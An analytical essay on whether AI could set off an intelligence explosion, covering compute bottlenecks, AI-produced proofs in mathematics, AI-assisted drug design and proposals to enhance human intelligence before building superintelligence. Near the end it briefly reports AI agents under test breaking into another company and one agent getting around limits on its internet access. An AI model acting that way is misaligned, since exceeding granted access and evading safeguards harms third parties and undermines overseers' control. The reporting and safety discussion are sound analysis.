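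Each kind of improvement therefore has its own version of $r$, and both have to exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share of tasks beyond AI's reach is shrinking, and got 3.45, with a plausible range from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency he got 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

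The 49 per cent figure assumes that the length of tasks AI can do will keep growing at the historical rate, so it is not a forecast. That assumption is hard to check now that METR's tests have run out of long tasks. The model also leaves out the computing power that companies need for experiments and for training new systems.

### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

AI systems that do research have to test their ideas, and large tests use a lot of computing power. Better software lets a company run more of these systems on the same machines, but they all have to share those machines for experiments.

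Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving thinking and experiments equal weight:

$$R = \sqrt{L \times C},$$

where $R$ is research output, $L$ is thinking and $C$ is computing power for experiments. The 900-fold increase in thinking in their scenario then speeds up software progress about 15-fold. Feedback becomes gentler too. With $r$ still at 1.2, each doubling of software quality speeds up growth by about 3.5 per cent instead of 7, and at 0.8 it slows growth by about 5 per cent instead of 10.

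This formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments, though at a worsening rate. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough good thinking can replace experiments, for example by identifying which ones are not worth running. If it is below 1, the computing power available for experiments caps research output, however many AI researchers there are.

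Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing power per employee, they must find it a good substitute for people. In symbols,

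$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{c} + \text{constant},$$

where $K$ is research computing, $H$ is staff, $w$ is pay and $c$ is the price of computing.

The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that thinking can replace computing power quite easily. But models grew, so an experiment on a state-of-the-art model used far more computing power in 2024 than in 2014. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its total computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that no amount of thinking can replace a missing experiment. In that case, software progress could explode only if human researchers were already enough to make it accelerate, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

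Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what a company used for training. An Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that OpenAI's research used about nine times as much computing power as its final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption matters most for the second estimate, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

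Researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by only 40 per cent, which suggests a milder limit. But Davidson and Houlden's scenario involves a larger cut. Each AI researcher would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that a human researcher has now and would think 30 times as fast, so it would have about a nine-hundredth as much computing power for the same amount of thinking.

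Training is a separate constraint. A study by Gundlach and colleagues, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms for initial training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Many improvements may therefore help only on bigger computers. If so, AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of computers would soon run out of useful improvements to find. Another possible explanation is that companies looked for improvements that work at large scale because they expected to have larger computers. In that case, AI systems could look for improvements that suit the computers they have.

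Freezing computing power would remove more than half of current growth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and software efficiency 3-fold. If computing power were frozen, software would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast to maintain the combined pace.

In practice the stock of computers will probably keep growing, because more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips. But factories and power stations take far longer to build than software, and local opposition can slow construction further. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

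The companies could do much to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and comparing their progress. AI agents could supply the extra labour, which would make the trial cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

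### Thorstad's objections and the newer evidence

Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. He disputes the strong claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds that of humans, perhaps by two or three orders of magnitude. He published his five objections in 2024, before most of the estimates above.

He begins with the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. World population rose faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is now likely to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This objection still holds against the strong claim, because a simulation that keeps its exponents constant cannot show that they will stay constant. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind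 likewise call such sustained growth a strong assumption and note that limits usually bend these curves into an S-shape long before they reach infinity. The claim that progress will be unusually fast for a few years is less extraordinary, and estimates of $r$ above and below 1 are enough to take it seriously.

Thorstad's next objection is that ideas get harder to find. New American drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, and he also cites Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems themselves. He is right, but falling research productivity does not by itself prevent acceleration. Chip density rose about three-million-fold, while the research needed to sustain its growth rose only 18-fold. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number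 of chip researchers, their number would have grown far faster than the problems got harder. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, and $r$ already includes both.

Physical limits are harder to dismiss, though it is also harder to say when they will take effect. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that dense circuits overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions. These obstacles would not stop a software loop from starting, because it could run for a while on existing chips. Software must have limits as well. Partly by comparing AI training with how people learn, Davidson and Houlden guess that AI able to do all AI research could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. They call this figure a massive uncertainty.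 The largest past gain they report is much smaller, a hundredfold in three years.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially.

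METR's time horizon, which came out the following year, is one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, however, rises by a roughly constant number of points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Whether progress looks linear depends largely on the choice of scale. Chess ratings look linear partly because every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. Like IQ points, these scores do not measure how much more a higher scorer can invent. The objection therefore does not show that progress must be slow, but it does expose a gap in the argument. The argument most needs an estimate of how much research each point of AI ability adds, and Cunningham and colleagues could not find a good one.

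Newer evidence best supports the objection about bottlenecks. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest does not change, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. A tenfold increase would still be enormous, and people can move their effort to the part that remains slow. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour on nine-tenths of research tasks could raise output several hundredfold. But the laboratories are far from that point. Agents still need people to choose the problems, step in and judge the results, and experiments still need computers.

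Bottlenecks can also make a loop accelerate for a while and then stall. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed, and progress then depends on parts of the system that AI has not learned to improve. AI research may also get better at producing systems that write code and prove theorems than ones with good judgment in messier fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than one across all abilities.

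## AI in mathematics and biology: what limits progress when thinking is cheap

Computers can quickly check much of the work in mathematics, whereas biologists have to grow cells, run experiments and test treatments on people. If human thinking is the main limit on planned change, abundant machine thinking should speed up both fields. If it is only one of several limits, mathematics should advance much faster than biology.

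### From benchmark problems to open ones

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared that it could no longer use the tier to tell the best systems apart.

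The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch had found and corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. But even if 42 per cent of the original tier was faulty and the early systems were marked wrong on every faulty problem, they would have solved less than 10 per cent of the sound ones.

Benchmark problems have known answers, so they cannot show whether AI can find new mathematics. Better evidence came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI sorted them into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63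 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case, and most of the others needed a general argument.

The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. But the model attempted about 4,000 problems, or nearly 11 for each result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000, at most about a month's pay for an American mathematician.

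### What a Lean proof checks

A proof that AI produces quickly is less useful if experts need years to check it. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer do the checking. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

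A proof assistant's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but not that the statement expresses the problem people care about. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a statement that uses subtraction carelessly can be much easier to prove than the original problem. Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Extra assumptions and placeholders for missing steps are easy to find because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on.

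The proof in Lean may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published both a paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, so the result probably stands, but people who study the paper are not studying the argument that the computer checked.

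Lean also does not show that a result is new. In August 2026 the company published ten results with formal proofs, and Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks those problems, pointed out that the model had only found published solutions he did not know about.

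OpenAI's October release has gone through only some of these checks. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reported the company's claim that it had formalised the main results of 300 manuscripts, or about 42 per cent. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share at about a third. Leech and colleagues noted that by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

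One of the best-known results was a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the geometry of shapes defined by equations. In late November the proof still had not passed verification, according to *FT* (2026), a 72news.ru summary of a Financial Times report.

### Six weeks to find a proof and a day to check it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how evenly the prime numbers lie along the number line. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean but no written proof.

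The main work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, according to the timeline in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Checking took a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. One independent checker took just over three minutes.

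Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Alpöge chose the general approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check of the Lean code and has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI. The 265-page second draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other claims but does not fully prove any of those claims (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

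The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet paid the $1 million it offers for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute does not consider formal verification enough, and mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

### Whether human reading is now the limit

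People can know that a theorem is true, and use it, without reading the proof. They need only check its formal statement and run the kernel. Many results in number theory have been proved only on the assumption that a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers an important part of that version, so it settles many of these results at once. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's Hodge result had simplified his work, although he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

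Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods they can use elsewhere, which takes far longer than running a program. Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. OpenAI published its own proof of the same conjecture four hours before Kogler posted his.

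If each of OpenAI's 372 families took two specialists ten working days to read, all of them would take about 34 working years. Thousands of mathematicians could share that work, but only a few people know any one speciality well enough, and the next release may come before they have finished. So human reading is probably now the limit on learning new methods.

AI may help with this too. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. AI systems have also become much better at translating existing mathematics into Lean. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 and could do it in 30 hours by November. The start-up Axiom Math reported finding 96 minor errors in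 47 published papers when it formalised a proof that had filled tens of thousands of pages.

A shorter formal proof is still not an explanation, because it may not show why anyone would think of its steps. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that people who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's release would find many uses for them, some practical. He adds that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. Human reading would then limit what people learn from mathematics, but not how fast mathematics advances.

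### When the work includes a laboratory

Someone has to test a discovery in biology on real molecules, cells or patients, so no program can certify it the way Lean certifies a theorem. According to Reuters, Anthropic said on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system (enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions). The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

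Both accounts can be true, since Claude may have noticed something the group had missed. But if the group's account is right, Claude was reasoning about years of other people's experiments. Alpöge and Claude also built on earlier work, including a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov. More thinking could in principle have recreated Stepanov's proof, but not the Copenhagen group's measurements. A dated record of what the group already knew and what Claude added would show how much a lack of better thinking had delayed the discovery.

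The drug rentosertib shows more clearly what takes time in drug development. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, using AI to choose a protein to target and to design a molecule that blocks it.

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target, then designing and testing molecules | 18 months |
| Further laboratory and animal tests | 12 months |
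| Early human trials, up to the first results in patients | 33 months |

Feng Ren and colleagues described the design work in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024. A year later, Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the drug still needed larger trials.

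The formula for the gain from faster typing also works for a whole project. If thinking takes up a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking ten times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Rentosertib's design stage took 18 of the 63 months, or 29 per cent. Even if the team had spent all of that time thinking, instant thinking would have made the project only about 1.4 times as fast. Chemists also had to make and test dozens of molecules during that stage, and larger trials would reduce the stage's share of the total time. But AI had probably already shortened the design stage, so thinking may take up more of an ordinary drug project.

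The formula assumes that the steps stay the same, but AI may help most by making some of them unnecessary. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, while determining a single structure in the laboratory can take months or years. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better predictions from AI raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, companies would need to test half as many drugs for each approval, even if no trial became shorter.

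### Two models of growth

The philosopher Magnus Vinding describes two simple models of technological growth that lead to very different expectations about AI. He distinguishes the mental abilities of individuals from the ability to achieve goals in general. Sending a spaceship to the Moon, for example, takes factories, fuel and organisation as well as clever people.

In the single-bottleneck model, individual minds are by far the main limit on growth. Once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks, that limit disappears, and the economy might double in months or weeks. In the many-bottleneck model, minds are one important input alongside energy, instruments, materials and factories. Better tools already help make the next tools, but the improvement spreads across a huge network of tools. Growth then continues at roughly its recent pace even after machines surpass people at most mental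 tasks.

Vinding finds the many-bottleneck model more plausible. Human brains have not grown over the past 20,000 years, while tools and shared knowledge have changed enormously. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world economic growth fell from over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s. He regards the slowdown as weak evidence.

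The record of computers is weak evidence for another reason. If arithmetic made up a tenth of the thinking in research, making it instantaneous would speed up the thinking as a whole by only 11 per cent. Even if minds were the only bottleneck, research would speed up only a little until machines could do nearly all of the thinking.

Mathematics comes closest to the single-bottleneck model. Once machines could do most of the thinking, hundreds of claimed results appeared at once, and the main limit became how fast people could read them. Biology looks more like the many-bottleneck model, because the drug rentosertib still needed years of tests after AI designed it.

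### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the strongest case against expecting ordinary growth. They argue that AI would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, and that AI research effort, once it matched human effort, would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued.

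They estimate that, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work, making a century of progress in a decade takes about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Even their conservative scenario gives a ten-million-fold increase in effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs experiments and equipment, and that some experiments, such as human drug trials, are hard to speed up. They add another factor of ten to the effort required and give three replies:

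- **Progress is an average across fields.** Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance so far that the total reaches a century's worth even if medicine stood still.
- **Experiments would get better and more numerous.** AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful ones and analysing the results. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and robots could later run them.
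- **AI would have advantages that people lack.** It could work faster, master many fields and concentrate on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

Whether a factor of ten is enough depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which is also the main uncertainty about computing power in AI research. By the speed-up formula, extra thinking can make a project ten times faster only if thinking takes up at least 90 per cent of its time. Faster and more expert AI raises $s$, but the time spent on everything else falls only if experiments become fewer or quicker.

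The averaging argument is arithmetically correct. If the fields that account for half of all progress moved 20 times as fast and the rest stopped, average progress would be ten times as fast. But penicillin, oral contraceptives, jet aircraft and nuclear power, which are all on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of what the past century produced, needed extensive physical testing. A decade that produced centuries' worth of new theorems but no new medicines would be very different from the past century.

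The reply about more and better experiments is stronger. Patients in the rentosertib trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, while the early trials took 33 months in all. Companies also spend time recruiting patients, getting approvals and analysing results, and more money or better planning could shorten that time.

Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster trials can go when a problem is urgent. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, after a trial with about 30,000 people. Design took less than 1 per cent of that period, so faster thinking would have saved almost no time. But the trials took months instead of the usual years because governments paid for factories in advance and regulators reviewed data as they arrived.

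Regulation can therefore limit progress, but governments can relax it. The averaging argument also applies to regulation, since strict rules for drugs would not slow mathematics. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast assumes that people do not collectively agree to slow AI down. Some rules exist because harm takes time to appear. A regulator can process an application faster, but cannot find out in six months what a drug does to people over ten years.

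Evidence from mathematics and biology makes a century of progress in a decade plausible for work that is mostly thinking, but does not yet support it for technology as a whole. A good test would be whether the average time from choosing a drug target to approval falls sharply over the next several years, or only the time spent on design.

### Whether change that people cannot follow is still planned

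Alpöge set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and chose an approach, but left much of the search for the proof to Claude. He made a small choice, like the person in Ashby's example who picks a plumber and leaves the secretary to find the phone number.

In a weaker sense, people still plan a change if they choose the goal and can test whether they have reached it. This is easier in mathematics, where experts can examine the statement of a theorem even when they cannot follow the proof. Goals in biology are harder to state completely, and a trial shows only the effects that its designers thought to measure, for as long as they measured them. If a drug that nobody understood had another effect years later, nobody would have planned it, even if an AI had designed the molecule carefully.

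Who chooses the goals also matters. OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems to evaluate a model. Bañuelos reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who had worked with the company since 2023, now thinks it used mathematics for its own purposes. More than 20 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have signed a declaration warning against solutions detached from human understanding, and over 8,000 other people have backed it.

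OpenAI planned the release but probably did not plan all of its effects on mathematicians. Some young researchers do not know whether to continue with problems that an unchecked manuscript may already have solved. Steven Sivek, of a mathematicians' association, says people have become more reluctant to share unfinished work. OpenAI has also withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while five physicists decide what to do with it. Other mathematicians cannot check the proof or plan their work around it.

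Faster change would make it harder for people to choose goals well. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, with people thinking no faster than they did. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People could still set goals at that speed, but they would often have to set new ones before seeing the results of the previous ones.

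## The proposal to improve people first, before superintelligent AI

If AI speeds up events while people think no faster, one response is to hold AI back until people can think better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, is the best-known advocate of this plan. He expects superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at every kind of mental work, to kill everyone unless its makers first work out how to build it so that it reliably acts in people's interests. He doubts that today's researchers are capable enough to solve this problem, known as the alignment problem, so he wants governments to halt AI development and biologists to use the time to produce people who can solve it.

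### A halt, then abler researchers

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain what they would do with a longer halt in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they had found the way to make gold. In most fields experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but the first serious mistake with a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. Einstein shows that a person can sometimes get a theory right from very little evidence. They hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein could do this more reliably, and would notice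 when they were fooling themselves.

They call enhancement the most promising of several options and admit it may not work. They also say it cannot run alongside AI development and is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. The problem would take many enhanced researchers years or decades, so the AI companies have to shut down first.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to enhancement, has described the biology in more detail. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets the goal of creating many people whose mental abilities are seven standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 205. Nobody knows what such a person could do. About one person in 780 billion would score that high, and 780 billion is several times the number of people who have ever lived.

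| Method | What it involves | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Making a baby from a cell that carries many variants linked to high IQ | Getting the cell into a state from which a healthy embryo develops; waiting for the child to grow up |
| Gene editing in adults | Changing the DNA of cells in a living brain | Reaching enough cells; much of the brain's development is already over |
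| Implants that link brain areas | Adding more than a million connections | Present implants have fewer than 10,000, and electrodes kill more cells than they record |
| Transplanted nerve cells | Adding over 100 million cells grown in a laboratory | Growing good cells and getting them to connect usefully |
| Brain emulation | Simulating a scanned brain on a computer | Poor knowledge of slow processes in nerve cells; partial success could itself produce dangerous AI |

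Benson-Tilsen ranks germline engineering first and thinks that editing adult brains would add two or three standard deviations at best. One reason, according to a commenter in *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence*, is that a few hundred edits to a single cell might be enough before birth, while an adult would need edits in billions of cells. Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs, brain training and language models as too weak.

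His estimate for germline engineering starts from a polygenic score that explains about 12 per cent of the variation in intelligence, a correlation of roughly a third. Repeated selection that raised the score by 10 standard deviations would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. With the accuracy Nucleus claims, the gain would be about 65 points. Even with that accuracy, descendants of average parents would need a score about 16 standard deviations higher to reach an IQ seven standard deviations above average. The calculation also assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up far beyond the observed range.

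### A plan that takes until the 2050s

Nobody can make such a child yet. One estimate, in a comment under Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong germline enhancement technically possible in 5 to 10 years. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, his term for cognitive enhancement.) An optimistic commenter in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* estimates 5 to 8 years. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up, and a critic in *New cause area human intelligence amplification* allows 20 to 25 years before they are active researchers.

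If serious work began now, the first improved people would start on the problem between about 2047 and 2062, and would then have to solve it. Another commenter guesses that the technology alone would take about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood safely before anyone tried larger changes.

The plan's supporters expect dangerous AI sooner than that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, writes in *The Problem* that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a reply to Benson-Tilsen's *Overview*, someone who had worked on enhancement for a few years before moving to alignment wrote that there was nowhere near enough time for even one generation.

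Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* (2026) that germline enhancement is almost useless if superintelligent AI arrives within 15 years. But he thinks nobody should be confident that it will, because current systems get most of their abilities from imitating human work and are still poor at forming good new concepts. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 count against this view, since an open problem has no existing proof to copy. They don't refute it, because people chose the problems and experts are still working out how new the ideas in the proofs are.

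He also argues that finishing sooner helps even when the odds are poor. Suppose dangerous AI has the same chance $h$ of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived after $t$ years is

$$(1-h)^t.$$

If $h$ is 5 per cent, this is 12.9 per cent after 40 years and 7.7 per cent after 50, so saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50 reduces the risk by about 5 percentage points. The reduction is about 1 point if $h$ is 10 per cent, and only about a hundredth of a point if $h$ is 20 per cent. These figures apply only if the enhanced people are certain to succeed.

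The same formula shows how much the plan depends on the length of the halt. Suppose that enhanced researchers need 30 years from now to grow up and solve the problem, and that a halt removes the risk while it lasts.

| Yearly chance of dangerous AI | Chance of reaching year 30 with no halt | With a two-year halt | With a 25-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 24% | 77% |
| 10% | 4% | 5% | 59% |
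| 20% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 33% |

### What the slowdown calls of 2026 asked for

The heads of AI companies who called for a slower pace in 2026 had a delay much shorter than 25 years in mind. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted "an extra year or two", and proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

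Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

OpenAI later slowed some of its work, after one of its agents got around the limits on its internet access on 20 September. The company paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

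But a company can reverse such decisions. In February Anthropic had already weakened a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the promise now applies only if Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China agreed to hold talks.

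An extra year or two could allow better tests and safeguards. It would end before the first enhanced child could read.

### The same future sooner, or a different future

A halt of several decades would also delay whatever good AI could do. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to weigh that delay against the danger. He graphs how good things are in each year as a curve over time, and the area under the curve is the total value of the future.

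Advancing progress slides the whole curve to the left. Suppose the height is 1 today, soon rises to 10, and stays there until humanity ends in a million years. The total area is about 10 million. If people reach every stage ten years sooner, they skip ten years at height 1 and gain ten years at height 10 before the end. In symbols, the gain is

$$\Delta V \approx (v_{\text{end}} - v_{\text{now}})\,\Delta t = (10 - 1)\times 10 = 90,$$

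which is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the total.

Extinction now would cut the curve to zero and lose all 10 million. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth about 100,000, over a thousand times as much as arriving ten years early. Ord uses the philosopher Nick Beckstead's term "trajectory change" for an action that changes the curve's later height or length instead of sliding it sideways.

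Bringing progress forward may even do harm. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord points out that if humanity dies from something it invents, faster progress may bring that invention sooner. If everything happened ten years earlier, people would skip ten years at today's level and gain no extra years at the end. Faster progress would not change the date of an extinction caused by the sun or an asteroid.

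Bostrom's pill is an advancement in Ord's sense, meaning that it would make progress happen sooner without changing its course. The same is true of most of the effects measured in the earlier sections. The plan to enhance people first works only if more capable people change the course.

In the example, a 30-year halt loses at most 270 units, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by even 1 in 37,000. The required reduction depends on the length of the future, and would be 2.7 percentage points if humanity had only a thousand years left. Ord also gives later years the same weight as present ones. About 60 million people die each year, and those whom AI-designed medicine would have saved during a halt could not benefit from it afterwards. A halt could also change humanity's course for the worse, for example by leaving the world with a government strong enough to enforce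 the halt forever.

### Whether abler people would steer better

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen mainly argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Trial and error can make up for a lack of understanding when mistakes are survivable. When mistakes aren't survivable, people have to foresee the problem, so better thinking should help careful people more than reckless ones. He adds that a society with millions of brilliant scientists would have less reason to gamble on superintelligence for cures, and that more capable AI researchers would see the danger in their own work sooner.

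He also uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord introduced in 2006. He asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk of extinction. If it would not, and if today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then more intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

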